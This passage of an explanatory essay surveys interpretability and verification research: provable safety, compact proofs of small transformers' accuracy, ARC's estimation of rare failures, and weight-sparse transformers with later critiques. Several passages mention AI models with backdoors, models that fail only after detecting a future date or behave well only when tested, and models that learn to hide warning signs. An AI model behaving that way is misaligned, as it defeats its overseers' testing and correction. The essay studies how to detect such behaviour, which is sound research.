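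Starting with easy specifications makes sense because each proof removes one type of failure. But their paper's subtitle makes a stronger claim, that provable safety is "the only path to controllable AGI". They support it with a theorem of Gödel's, from which they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AI might then find.

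This argument is correct for a precise model of a finite computer, where checking every possible state would count as a proof. But one gigabyte of memory can be in 2 to the power of 8 billion states, which is too many to check. The shortest proof that a system is safe might be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence of danger. A rule against running any system that has not been proved safe would therefore ban many safe systems.

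### Sensors, people and pixels

A specification can refer only to things in the formal model. For the adder, these are binary digits, which are enough to specify it completely. Software that acts in the physical world receives numbers from sensors and sends numbers to machines, so a rule about people has to be expressed as a rule about those numbers.

Suppose a drone must stay at least ten metres from people. Engineers can prove that the software steers away whenever the drone's detector reports a person within ten metres. To prove that the drone keeps its distance, they would also have to show that the detector misses no one, which requires a definition of which grids of pixels contain a person. Nobody can write that definition by hand. The best available one is a trained image classifier, the kind of network the proof was supposed to replace.

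Engineers could instead give the drone a rule that doesn't mention people, such as never leaving a fenced area. They can state this rule in coordinates, and it may be enough if they keep everyone out of the area. A proof that the drone follows the rule still relies on the position sensor, the motors and the wind behaving as modeled. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among the open problems and suggest comparing several sensors so that a hacked or broken one stands out. They also call for bounds on the errors in models of physical systems. These measures could make a proof about the drone much more useful, but it would still depend on assumptions that people have to test in the real world.

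### How much knowledge fits in code

Any neural network is already code in a trivial sense. The formula b + ReLU(a − b) is a one-line program, and a language model is an extremely long one. But Tegmark and Omohundro need code that somebody can prove something useful about. They consider language models "far too messy" to verify easily, so their plan requires a different program with the same abilities.

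For language tasks, it isn't clear what to prove about such a program. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that neural networks trained to translate outperform anything people know how to code. People also don't know how to write a formal rule that separates good translations from bad ones. It could be proved that a translation program always finishes and never sends the text to anyone else. These guarantees are worthwhile, but they don't ensure accurate translation, since a program that translates every sentence as "hello" could meet them too.

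Medical tasks vary more in how well they suit verified code. A program can calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function, and a proof can show that the dose never exceeds a stated maximum. Recognising a tumour on a scan is more like recognising a person in the drone's camera. Goodfire's blood test for Alzheimer's falls in between. Its 11 measurements fit easily into code, but a proof would show only that the program weighs them as stated. Doctors would still need to test the program on patients to find out whether its diagnoses are right.

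In his 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model would turn out to store facts, and only a small part algorithms. Researchers could then separate the two and prove things about the algorithms, which would be a much smaller task. For instance, a program could look up drug interactions in a table, and a proof could guarantee that it warns about every dangerous pair listed. But the proof wouldn't show that the table is correct or complete. Much of what a doctor knows, such as how strongly a vague symptom should count when several others are present, is neither a clean fact nor a clean algorithm.

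Steiner's objection that a useful network is larger than anyone's model of it applies here too. Verified code doesn't have to be small enough for people to read, which helps, but a person or a machine still has to find it. MIPS has found such code for networks with hidden states of up to seven numbers. Vericoding has produced much more complicated programs, but for problems that programmers already knew how to solve.

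### Does the extractable share grow?

In 2025, Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He said that cats can't write code at all, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into Python. If he is right, a system close to superintelligence should be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code.

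Comparing cats with people gives only weak evidence for a trend. People also know a lot that they can't write down. Native speakers can tell at once that a sentence sounds wrong, but many can't state the rule it breaks. Intelligence seems to help people describe procedures that they follow consciously, such as long division, more than skills such as recognising a face. An AI might be better than people at describing its own skills, because it could run experiments on a copy of its network, but those experiments would themselves be interpretability research.

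The conjecture could also be true without making verified code competitive. Suppose a weak network has 100 useful skills and can turn 10 of them into code, while a stronger one has 10,000 and can turn 5,000 into code. The share that can be turned into code rises from 10% to 50%, but the number of skills left out rises from 90 to 5,000. A company that insisted on verified code would give up more skills than before, and its rivals would have a greater incentive to run the whole network.

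Timing is another difficulty, because if most knowledge becomes extractable only near superintelligence, people have to build the dangerous system before they can get its safe replacement, and contain it while it writes the code. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro treated the need for a very intelligent model as a weakness of having models write out their own knowledge, whereas the 2025 conjecture presents much the same relationship as a reason for hope.

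Researchers could test Tegmark's conjecture on existing models by measuring how well several models of increasing ability perform a skill such as translation, then having each model write a program that does the same job without a neural network. If better models' programs recovered a larger share of those models' own performance, this would support the conjecture. The vericoding benchmarks don't measure this, because they test whether a model can meet somebody else's specification, and a model can get better at that without getting better at turning its own skills into code.

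## Using an explanation to prove a network's accuracy

MIPS replaced networks with code, but people who keep a network need a proof about the network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some small transformers compute their answers, then used this knowledge to shorten proofs of the transformers' accuracy.

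### Attend to the largest number, then copy it

The task is to return the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 transformers on it from different random starting points. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, they answer correctly for 99.92% of all possible lists.

The attention head divides its attention among the four numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one would. In the list 20, 50, 3, 49, the 50 therefore gets about 77% of the attention, the 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none. The head then copies what it attends to, so it raises the score of the answer 50 the most, and the network returns the answer with the highest score.

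This description leaves out some small effects. The order of the list slightly changes the attention, and the last number also affects the scores through a path that bypasses the head. Removing the effect of order on attention raised average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists.

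### A guaranteed minimum

Gross and colleagues prove theorems of this form:

expected score ≥ b

Here a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and every list is equally likely, so the expected score is the network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a procedure that calculates b from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the procedure never returns more than the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

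Anyone can prove b = 0 without looking at the network. At the other extreme, a computer can run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. It also requires no understanding of the network, and it soon becomes impractical for longer lists. With ten numbers, there would be more than a billion billion lists.

A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, which is difficult when parts of the network are unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 5 points, and an unexplained part can change this lead by up to 6 points but on nearly every list changes it by less than 1. A researcher doing an ordinary ablation could replace that part with its average and conclude that the network is right. But a proof has to allow for a 6-point change on this list, so the researcher has to count the list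 as wrong or check it individually, which is the work that the proof was supposed to avoid. In what Gross and colleagues call a *pessimal ablation*, they set whatever they can't explain to the values that do the most damage.

### The price of a shorter proof

The first way to reduce the number of cases to check relies on the attention head's output being a weighted average. In the list 12, 30, 50, 20, the largest number is 50 and the last is 20, which leaves 12 and 30. If the network answers correctly both when the remaining places hold only 12s and when they hold only 30s, possibly with extra copies of the 50 or the 20, then it also answers correctly for the original list. The researchers prove this for every network of this design, so they need to consider only three different numbers at a time. They also take the worst case over the order of the list instead of checking each order.

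The resulting proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every list, and it certifies an accuracy of 95.3%. The number of operations also grows much more slowly with the length of the list.

To shorten the proof further, the researchers rely on more of the mechanism. Small numbers get very little attention, so the researchers group together all the numbers far enough below the largest one and assume the network receives the most harmful of them. They also calculate the worst effect of the last number separately from the worst effect of the others.

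| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Consider three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers and separate the worst cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

These figures are averages over the same 151 networks, so the percentages fall because the proofs guarantee less of the networks' accuracy, not because the networks got worse.

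The averaging trick in the last two rows avoids combining worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. The first part is 10 when the last number is even and 0 when it is odd. The second is 0 when the last number is even and 10 when it is odd, plus or minus 1 in either case depending on some other number. The lead is never less than 9. But adding the worst value of each part gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which would require the last number to be both odd and even. The trick moves the second part's average for each last number (0 or 10) into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second is never below −1, so the lead is guaranteed to be at least 9.

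### Grading explanations

Gross and colleagues think proofs like these can measure how good an explanation is. If an explanation leaves out something important, any short proof based on it has to use the worst case for the missing part, which lowers the bound on accuracy. A proof covers every possible input, while the earlier tests of faithfulness used ablations on chosen inputs.

The researchers could check this across the 151 networks. According to their explanation, the attention a number receives depends only on its size. In the average network, this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next-strongest pattern in the attention scores, but the ratio varies between networks. When proofs kept only the main pattern, bounds tended to be higher in networks where it was more dominant, even though the proofs were the same length. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio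 accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. So faithfulness seems to matter, but much of the variation comes from other factors.

The bound also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. The averaging trick doubled the certified accuracy without any change to the networks. A low bound may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that nobody has found a good way to use it. A high bound is evidence of understanding only if the proof is short, since checking every list gives the best possible bound without requiring any understanding.

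Researchers have since tried compact proofs on networks that learn modular addition (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2) and other group operations. A group operation combines two items from a set into a third according to certain rules. For example, shuffling five cards one way and then another has the same result as a single shuffle.

These tasks are useful because researchers have disagreed about how networks solve them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recall that two teams studying the same algorithmic task published explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. They consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations, because accuracy and simplicity in an explanation both lead to a better proof. Each team could turn its explanation into a proof, and the explanation whose proof certified higher accuracy in the same number of operations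 would be better supported. The comparison would work only if both teams had put similar effort into their proofs.

### Small errors in their worst combination

The attention scores in Gross and colleagues' networks come from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). If the researchers multiply them first and then keep only the main pattern, they lose very little. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but each would then have its own small error, and the proof must allow for those errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Another shortcut, for the path that bypasses the head, certified only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists on average.

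For example, suppose 100 unexplained effects each change the right answer's lead by +1 or −1, and the lead would otherwise be 50. If their signs are independent, like coin flips, the chance that they eliminate the lead is less than one in a million. In the worst case, they all subtract 1 and the lead becomes −50. A proof has to use the worst case unless someone can show that it never happens.

This problem gets worse in deeper networks. If each of ten layers could triple an error that reaches it, the proof would have to allow for the error growing nearly 60,000 times, even if errors usually shrink or cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel, in which case better interpretability would not fix the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

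### What an average leaves out

Testing is hard to beat for finding only the average accuracy. Running one of these networks on 10,000 random lists would usually give its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. A proof offers certainty instead of high probability, but for most purposes a guaranteed 95.3% is less informative than an estimate of 99.92% with a small margin of error.

Neither result is much evidence about rare harmful behaviour. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might do anything. Even the exact figure of 99.92% leaves about 13,000 wrong answers, and the average doesn't show whether they are near misses or something worse. An otherwise perfect network with a backdoor that triggered on a single list would have an accuracy of 99.999994%. A proof that there is no backdoor would therefore have to account for every list, which means b would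 have to be exactly 100%.

The theorem also allows other scores. Researchers could give harmful outputs 0 and all others 1 if they can define harm precisely, which is the specification problem again. Even a bound of 99.9999% would permit 1,000 harmful outputs in a billion uses.

An average also depends on which inputs are common. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers in 2025 might almost never see it fail, but in 2032 it could fail constantly.

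### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, funded Gross and colleagues' project. ARC is now trying to replace worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates, which assume that unexplained effects are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. These estimates can be wrong, unlike the bound from a valid proof. With the 100 unexplained effects, a heuristic estimate would put the chance of failure below one in a million.

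The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how such estimates could help with safety. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Testers would need around 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this by running the whole system, but only about three million to estimate the three conditions separately.

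The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If the same trigger sets off all three, the real chance could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC argues that a connection like this has a structural cause somewhere in the network, and that a good explanation would include it. Its researchers don't expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use them to calculate the estimate.

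They also don't extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all of the first 100 inputs. Extrapolating from that sample would give an average of 1. ARC's kind of estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep the prediction of 0 for the rest until given an explanation for the pattern. This seems an unreasonable way to predict ordinary behaviour, and without the right explanation the estimate would be badly wrong. It makes more sense for a network that might behave well only when tested.

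ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator of this kind that, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*. In 2025, it reported a method that met this standard for estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of many randomly placed planes. It also reported early results for random networks and partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

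### Success with random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the full results for random networks in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of layers without attention. The weights are random, as they would be before training. The task is to estimate a network's average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

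We can do this by hand for the small network from the start, y = b + ReLU(a − b). Suppose a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then a − b has mean 0 and variance 2, and a standard formula gives the average of ReLU(a − b) as 1/√π, about 0.564. The average of b is 0, so the average output is also 0.564, which we found without running the network. An estimate from running it on 1,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.026.

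In a deeper network, the activations stop following a normal distribution after the first ReLU units. Wu and colleagues therefore pass a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary can include the average of each activation, how pairs of activations vary together, and corrections that involve three or four activations at once. Including more corrections generally makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, but the estimate takes longer to compute.

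The tested networks had 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best methods had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Comparing at equal operation counts also favors these methods, because they often take longer to run than sampling.

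The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers changed the last layer so that the average output became the probability of an unusual event. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events with a probability below 1 in 5,695. Their method's error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer, at roughly two in a million.

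If this worked on real models, developers could train against failures they had never seen. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) points out that ordinary training may never sample a rare dangerous event, so the model never learns to avoid it. An estimate calculated from the weights could still reveal the danger, and training could then reduce it. In a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

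### Trained networks are much harder

In a network with random weights, complicated relationships among many activations are usually weak enough to ignore. Training can make some of them important, and a backdoor may depend on one of these. The method for random networks cannot identify which relationships to track.

Even tiny networks are still hard to explain fully. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. The largest one that its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and failed. Gross and colleagues worked with transformers larger than either, but proved only a lower bound on their accuracy, whereas ARC wants an estimate as accurate as one from sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

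The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers found that several of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far with one item left out. This makes sense because when the item left out is the largest in the list, the largest remaining number is the second largest overall. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that reached 99% accuracy.

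So they understood enough to build a more accurate replacement, but not enough to explain the original. They couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their own design, and their approximations became less reliable for more complicated ones. ARC said it would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one.

For larger models, ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. One reason is that cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could recover the explanation from the finished model. This would seriously limit outside auditors, who might get the final weights but no record of the training.

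The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the plan, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure of this kind. It also says ARC has spent little time on the problem of real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Hilton has announced a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it is for random networks.

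In *Returning to ARC*, published in 2026, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. If the approach won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

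## Language models trained to have readable circuits

Trained networks are hard to explain partly because ordinary training does nothing to keep them readable. ARC's researchers could not fully explain one with 432 parameters. Rudin advised building readable models from the start, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

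### Keeping only the largest weights

The layers of a transformer communicate through a shared list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). In most of the team's models, this list has 2,048 numbers, called channels. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every channel, so training can easily mix features through superposition. This mixing is much harder when a neuron has only a handful of connections.

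After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if the limit is two and a matrix holds the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, they keep 0.9 and −0.7. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the kept weights. Training works better when the model starts dense, so they lower the limit gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also zero three quarters of the activations at many points in the network.

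The models learned to predict Python code generated entirely by GPT-4 models. About 10 billion of the 35 billion tokens were kept simple and repetitive so that small models would be more likely to form clear circuits.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

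To find the circuit for a task, they give every *node* an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one of the shared channels. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. An automatic procedure then adjusts the switches to reduce both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at an average value, as in Wang and colleagues' ablations, with the average here taken over all the training data.

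The procedure looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss (prediction error) of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the circuit was *sufficient*, meaning that it could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. They also tested whether it was *necessary*, meaning that the model failed when they removed only the circuit. Their circuits passed both tests and were about 16 times smaller than circuits that did the tasks equally well in dense models with the same training loss.

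Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because training has more possible places to put those weights.

### How the model closes a quotation

After the unfinished line of code `print("hello`, the next token should be `")`. If the string had opened with a single quotation mark, the correct token would be `')`. The model treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, `("` or `('`.

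First, the opening token puts numbers into the shared channels to show which of the two tokens it is. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these numbers. One produces a positive signal for either opening quotation mark, so Gao and colleagues call its output a "quote detector". The other produces a "quote type" signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer then passes the quote type to the last token. In attention, each token has a *key*, which affects how much attention it receives, and a *value*, which is the information it passes on. The attending token has a *query*, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys best match that query. The last token's query is always the same positive number and the keys come from the quote detector, so the last token attends to the opening quotation mark rather than to the words in between.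 The values come from the quote type, so the head copies a positive or negative number to the last token, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

With simplified numbers, the signals look like this:

| Token | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) |
|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | +1 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 |

The head copies +1 and the model closes with `")`. If we replace the second token with `('`, its type becomes −1 and the model closes with `')`.

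The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. But its four central components (the two neurons, the key and query channel, and the value channel) have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. The other 32 do things that the explanation of this task doesn't cover. The researchers checked one node on all kinds of training text and found that it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a clear example, and others are less tidy.

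### A failure that the circuit predicted

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. One of them determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it shrinks as the list gets longer. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket and a nested list has two. After ten tokens, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if no more opening brackets appear, the nested list's average falls to 0.1 by token 20, so the list looks flat.

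The researchers predicted that the model would make this mistake on long lists, and the full model, with nothing removed, did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Correctly predicting the whole model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit with a low loss.

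This circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the model than the quotation circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run.

Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and a matrix with a few nonzero weights scattered through it has no such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply these blocks are about 16 times faster than everything else on the chip combined. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that even purpose-built chips could never make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that these models are "unlikely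 to ever reach frontier capabilities".

They also could not scale the method past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still states this limit. By comparison, GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), adds that large parts of even the small sparse models remain uninterpreted.

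### Bridges to an existing model

Even if nobody will deploy a sparse model, it might help people understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connect the two with *bridges*. Before each attention and MLP layer, one half of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back.

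The researchers also train on mixed runs, because translation alone would not make the two models compute in the same way. A mixed run starts in one model, crosses a bridge partway through and finishes in the other, and its final predictions are trained to match the dense model's. If this worked perfectly, people could swap any layer of the dense model for its sparse counterpart and get the same answer. To save compute, the researchers train only on runs that cross once.

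The researchers tested bridges between a four-layer dense model and two four-layer sparse models. In the first test, they gave the models a double-quoted string and changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single-quoted string. They translated that change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, and the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to add a colon after `return True`, where none belongs, but the effect was weaker.

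In two hand-picked cases, Gao and colleagues found a readable channel in the sparse model and used it to steer a small dense one. They call this preliminary. The steering doesn't establish that the dense model has the same circuit, because pushing activations in the right direction can change an answer whatever mechanism normally produces it. They also didn't show that the sparse model can replace the dense one across its whole range of behaviour. They suggest that developers could build a bridged sparse model only for inputs that matter to safety, such as those involving deception or refusals.

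### Small circuits that mislead

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication he carried out in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. He trained two-layer models on simple stories and looked for circuits for three language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked readable. But he gives four reasons to doubt that they match what the full models compute.

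Pruning can find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. Drori used pruning to look for circuits that continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "he" or "she", needs about 10.

The second concerns an attention head that, in the full model, attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit for "he" and "she", the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still works because the only values left are large on names and tiny elsewhere, but it leaves out the step of attending to the name, which mattered in the full model.

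Pruning can also change what a node means. One node is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. Another detects questions only after pruning, so a label based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the full model.

The last problem, and the most serious for an auditor, is that pruning can find a rule that doesn't explain the full model's behavior. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. All the sentences that Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names have the same gender, that rule would always give the wrong answer, but the full model is right 81% of the time. Drori ran the pruning from 100 different random starting points. Of the 77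 runs that reached the target loss, many found only the wrong rule.

Pruning can do this because it looks for any set of nodes that gives the right answers. Suppose four nodes add 4, −3, 2 and −3 to the score for a word. The total is 0, so together they make the word neither more nor less likely in the full model. A circuit that keeps only the first and third nodes gives the word a score of 6. One reply to Drori's post describes a similar effect in other work, where researchers could get almost any result by removing nodes that cancel out in the right way.

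It is less clear how much of this applies to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits. He concedes that averages might have been more faithful, though a circuit for "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 nodes. In another reply, someone who appears to be one of the OpenAI researchers says that zeros generally gave larger circuits in their experiments, but calls the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

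The necessity test would catch the nonsense circuit, since removing that circuit can't destroy an ability the model never had. It might miss the wrong pronoun rule, because that circuit could include nodes that the full model needs for the correct rule. The bracket circuit has stronger support than either test can give, since researchers used it to predict mistakes in the unpruned model.

Gao and colleagues had already accepted that their circuits fail a stricter standard called *causal scrubbing*. Under this standard, researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on real text, not just its average, and to swap any two values that supposedly mean the same thing. The team argued that using averages was unlikely to make circuits look much better than they are, but Drori's results make that harder to assume without checking.

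The reply about cancelling nodes proposes testing a circuit against an opponent. Researchers choose the nodes to keep, and the opponent then chooses which of the others to remove and which to leave running, to cause the most errors. A faithful circuit should still work under this test. The test resembles the worst cases that Gross and colleagues had to allow for in their proofs, and it needs limits for a similar reason, because an unrestricted opponent could break a good circuit by exploiting random noise.

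Drori says his results count against the pruning method and not against sparse training. He suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the pruning problem by studying individual weights without pruning the model. To learn when each weight matters, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* set single nonzero weights in MLP layers to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule is that the current word is `import` or `from`.

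They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undoes at most 25%. A rule that covers more than half the text doesn't count, which excludes empty ones such as "always".

By this test, 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense models. These figures come from the study's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. The full paper adds a stricter test, in which a rule must do reliably well on ten separate samples of text.

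| Model | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the gap. Most of the dense models' apparent successes seem to have come from a lucky choice of text. The absolute percentages are less certain. They changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

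So the advantage of sparse training doesn't depend on a pruning method that may be flawed. But even in the best model, about 85% of the surviving weights failed the stricter test. Some of them may have roles that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. An auditor who knows that a weight is active on `import` can't tell from that what the model does next.

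### Is full understanding a sensible goal?

Some interpretability researchers, notably at Google DeepMind, have turned from explaining whole networks to more practical goals. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues against giving up on full explanations. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and researchers can piece together the wrong picture. He compares understanding the model's internals to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. He thinks this understanding matters most when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming.

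He also argues that a safety method may stop working without warning on future models, and that people have a better chance of foreseeing the failure if they know why the method works.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, while his team explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is awkward, because Wang and colleagues studied an existing model and his team built new ones. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, which he takes as a sign that the field has room to measure improvement, though it also shows that the goal is still far off.

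The main objection in the replies is close to Steiner's, that a capable model contains more detail than any person can keep in mind. Even to answer a single question with certainty, somebody would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The critic also questions why the work should be called ambitious if it aims only for a more reliable answer. A supporter of Gao's view replies that practical methods have limited potential, because developers who train a model against a warning sign may teach it to hide the sign, whereas understanding the cause could let them fix the problem itself.

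Both sides want some of this research to continue and disagree largely about what to expect from it. The critic's point about certainty seems right for frontier models, but it is weaker against Gao's nearer target, an interpretable version of GPT-1, which had about 117 million parameters. Gao expects that studying such a model would show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. In his short summary of the sparse transformer paper, he describes the long-term aim as a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which could help people develop a general theory of how such systems think.

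Gao doesn't expect companies to train their best models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train new models a downside he accepts because the circuits are so clean. Circuit size may be a problem even for research. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of his summary, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, people might need AI to make sense of them, and some behaviour may have no simple description.

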